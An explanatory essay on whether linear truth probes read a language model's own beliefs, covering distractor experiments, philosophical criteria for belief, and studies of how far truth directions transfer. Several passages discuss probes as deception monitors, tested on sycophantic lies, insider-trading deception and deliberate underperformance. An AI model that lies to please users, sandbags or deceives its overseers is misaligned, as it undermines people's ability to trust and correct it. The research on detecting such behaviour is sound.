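Farquhar and colleagues tested this with movie reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The method was supposed to find whether each review was positive or negative, and with ordinary prompts it usually did. They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest.

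Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Farquhar and colleagues trained the probe from 50 random starting points, and many of the resulting probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Two simpler methods, one that finds the direction of greatest variation in the activations and one that sorts them into two clusters, also mostly tracked the added word. They concluded that all these methods find whatever feature is most prominent.

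Real data rarely contains anything like this, so they also inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, which was randomly positive or negative for each review. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion but not the sentiment of the review. A single mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla. A model trained to follow instructions was more resistant, and they used five mentions to get a similar effect.

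In a subtler version, the prompt said that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers about any text that describes a company, but it didn't include her opinion on the text in question. When the text was about a company, almost half of the probes gave the answer she would have given, though they did relatively well on other topics. The model trained to follow instructions remained accurate in this test.

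These probes resemble the human simulator, since they seem to report what someone else would say. Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation for the test with stated opinions, which is that the probe may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. But they doubt that stronger consistency conditions would solve the problem. Representing what many different groups believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

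### What should count as the network's own belief?

Consistency alone is too weak a requirement, and so is accuracy, as the trouble with negations showed. Philosophers have therefore proposed combining several requirements.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry *information* about the property, the system must *use* that information in its task, and the activations must be able to *misrepresent* the property. Her example of misrepresentation is a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it has represented "waltzes" as a verb.

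Harding turns the first two requirements into tests. Activations carry information about a property if we can train a probe that predicts it on new examples. To test for use, we change the activations so that probes predict the property less accurately, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the model does its task worse. The change must lower the accuracy of every probe that plausibly resembles the way the rest of the network reads the activations. Harding suggests considering only linear probes, and only the smallest that work, but says that fully specifying the plausible probes is an open problem.

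Herrmann and Levinstein ask specifically what would make something in a language model count as a belief. They give four requirements, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: what we read from the model should be mostly true on subjects where we expect the model to be right.
- *Coherence*: the readings should fit together logically, cover combinations such as "A and B", and stay the same when we rephrase a sentence.
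- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading should work across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the representation when it produces its output.

They illustrate use with a model that advises someone leaving the house in the rain to take an umbrella. If we push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false" and it then recommends holding a newspaper overhead, we have some evidence that it was using the belief. In general, use is hard to test because we don't know how the model's overall algorithm uses its beliefs, and true beliefs would help it deceive people as well as inform them.

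We can apply these requirements to three of the bad readings described above.

| | Letter-counting probe | Reporter with an encyclopedia | Alice's opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | fails | passes | passes only if Alice is usually right |
| Coherence | fails when we rephrase the question | passes | passes if her opinions are coherent |
| Uniformity | passes | passes | may pass |
| Use | fails | fails | may pass |

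Only the requirement that a network use the information rules out an encyclopedia it never consults, and the result depends on how we test for use. Flexible alignment maps and parasite features can both pass a swap test. Removing the information is a better test here. If the network never consulted the encyclopedia, it should do equally well without the information the reporter was reading, provided that we leave the rest of the sentence's information intact.

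Harding's requirement that error be possible also helps show whether a reporter is reading the model's own belief. Suppose a model treats Sydney as the capital of Australia and plans a diplomat's trip accordingly. A reporter that read the model's belief would output Sydney, while one that relied on an encyclopedia would credit the model with knowing that the capital is Canberra.

Herrmann and Levinstein see no need for a separate requirement that a representation can be wrong. They argue that anything that represents truth could assign the wrong truth value, and that testing whether a model uses a representation involves making the representation do so. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the requirement too, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain success or failure. It also objects that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, which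 makes claims about what a model represents less general.

Alice's opinion is harder to exclude, because a model might really represent it and use it to predict what she will say. We can reject it as inaccurate if she is often wrong and we know the right answers. But if she is wrong only about things that nobody can check, none of the four requirements clearly separates her opinion from the model's own belief.

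### How far do truth probes transfer?

Uniformity is the easiest of these requirements to test on a large scale, by training a probe on one kind of statement and testing it on another. The usual score is the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

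*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports such tests on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Paris is in France", layers 4 to 10 | The same kind of statement with "not" | about 0 |
| One-step arithmetic, layer 25 | Simple statements about cities | 0.96 |
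| Counting in a list of two cities | Counting in a list of five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting in a list of five cities | New examples of the same task | 0.82 |
| Two-step arithmetic | Three-step arithmetic | below 0.65 |

In the early layers, the probe is nearly perfect on plain statements but gets negated ones backward, as we would expect if it detected only whether the city and country match. By the middle layers it handles both, so the model seems to compute something closer to truth over successive layers. Probes trained on one-step arithmetic also work on statements about cities, which is good evidence for a shared representation because the wording is so different.

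The failures are harder to interpret. The model may be unable to do three-step arithmetic without writing out the steps, in which case there is no knowledge for a probe to find. That explanation doesn't fit the counting task, where a probe trained directly on lists of five cities scores 0.82. The direction a probe finds also depends on the prompt. For simple facts, the directions found with and without an instruction to judge correctness are almost at right angles.

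A probe may also succeed because the wording of a statement is enough to predict whether it is true. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this for an influential set of truth probes from 2023 by trying to predict truth from short sequences of words, without access to a model. This does little better than chance on most of the sets of statements, so the original probes were not just picking up clues in the wording. But they sometimes transferred poorly. A probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another got 7% of the "smaller than" statements right in a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in a 70-billion-parameter model.

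*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others. They also worked on some existing tests of deception, including insider trading and deliberately poor performance.

The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two new kinds of lying. In one, the model first answered a science question, then answered it again for a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. The researchers counted a switch to the user's answer as a *sycophantic* lie, one told to please the user. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the lie. The score fits neither a probe for literal truth, which would get these cases backward, nor a probe for honesty,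 which would get them right.

A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single kind fails to find it. They acknowledge that the general direction may be only a combination of narrower ones, which would make it much less like a single belief.

Labeling a switched answer as a sycophantic lie also assumes that the model still believes its first answer. If someone with a doctorate in mathematics prefers answer A, a model might switch to A because it now considers A more likely. We would not have even labels like these for the diamond, because nobody can collect examples of tampering that people are unable to detect.

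### Do models use what the probes find?

Ying and colleagues also tested whether truth directions affect a model's answers. They used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They shifted the model's activations along a truth direction and measured the change in the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's.

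Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this measure by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, possibly because it mixes sycophancy with factual truth. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered it even more. The helpful directions mostly raised the measure when the correct answer was already more likely, and did little when the wrong answer was. Ying and colleagues describe the effects as modest.

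This is only weak evidence that the model uses the feature, because a parasite feature could have the same effect. The direction that worked best for detecting all kinds of lies made factual answers slightly worse, so the best direction for monitoring a model may not be one that the model relies on.

Ying and colleagues removed truth directions from the activations, but they then tested new probes, not the model's answers. The new probes could still read truth from what remained. They found one direction that worked across all the kinds of truth, removed it, and found another, and the first five such directions were all accurate. Since the other directions would still carry the same information, removing one would tell us little about whether the model uses that information. We could remove all of them, but then it would be difficult to leave everything else unchanged, as Harding's test requires.

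In these models, the truth of many simple statements is easy to read from the activations. Training probably produced this, since a linear probe could not have supplied the facts itself. There is much weaker evidence that the models rely on a general representation of truth when they answer.
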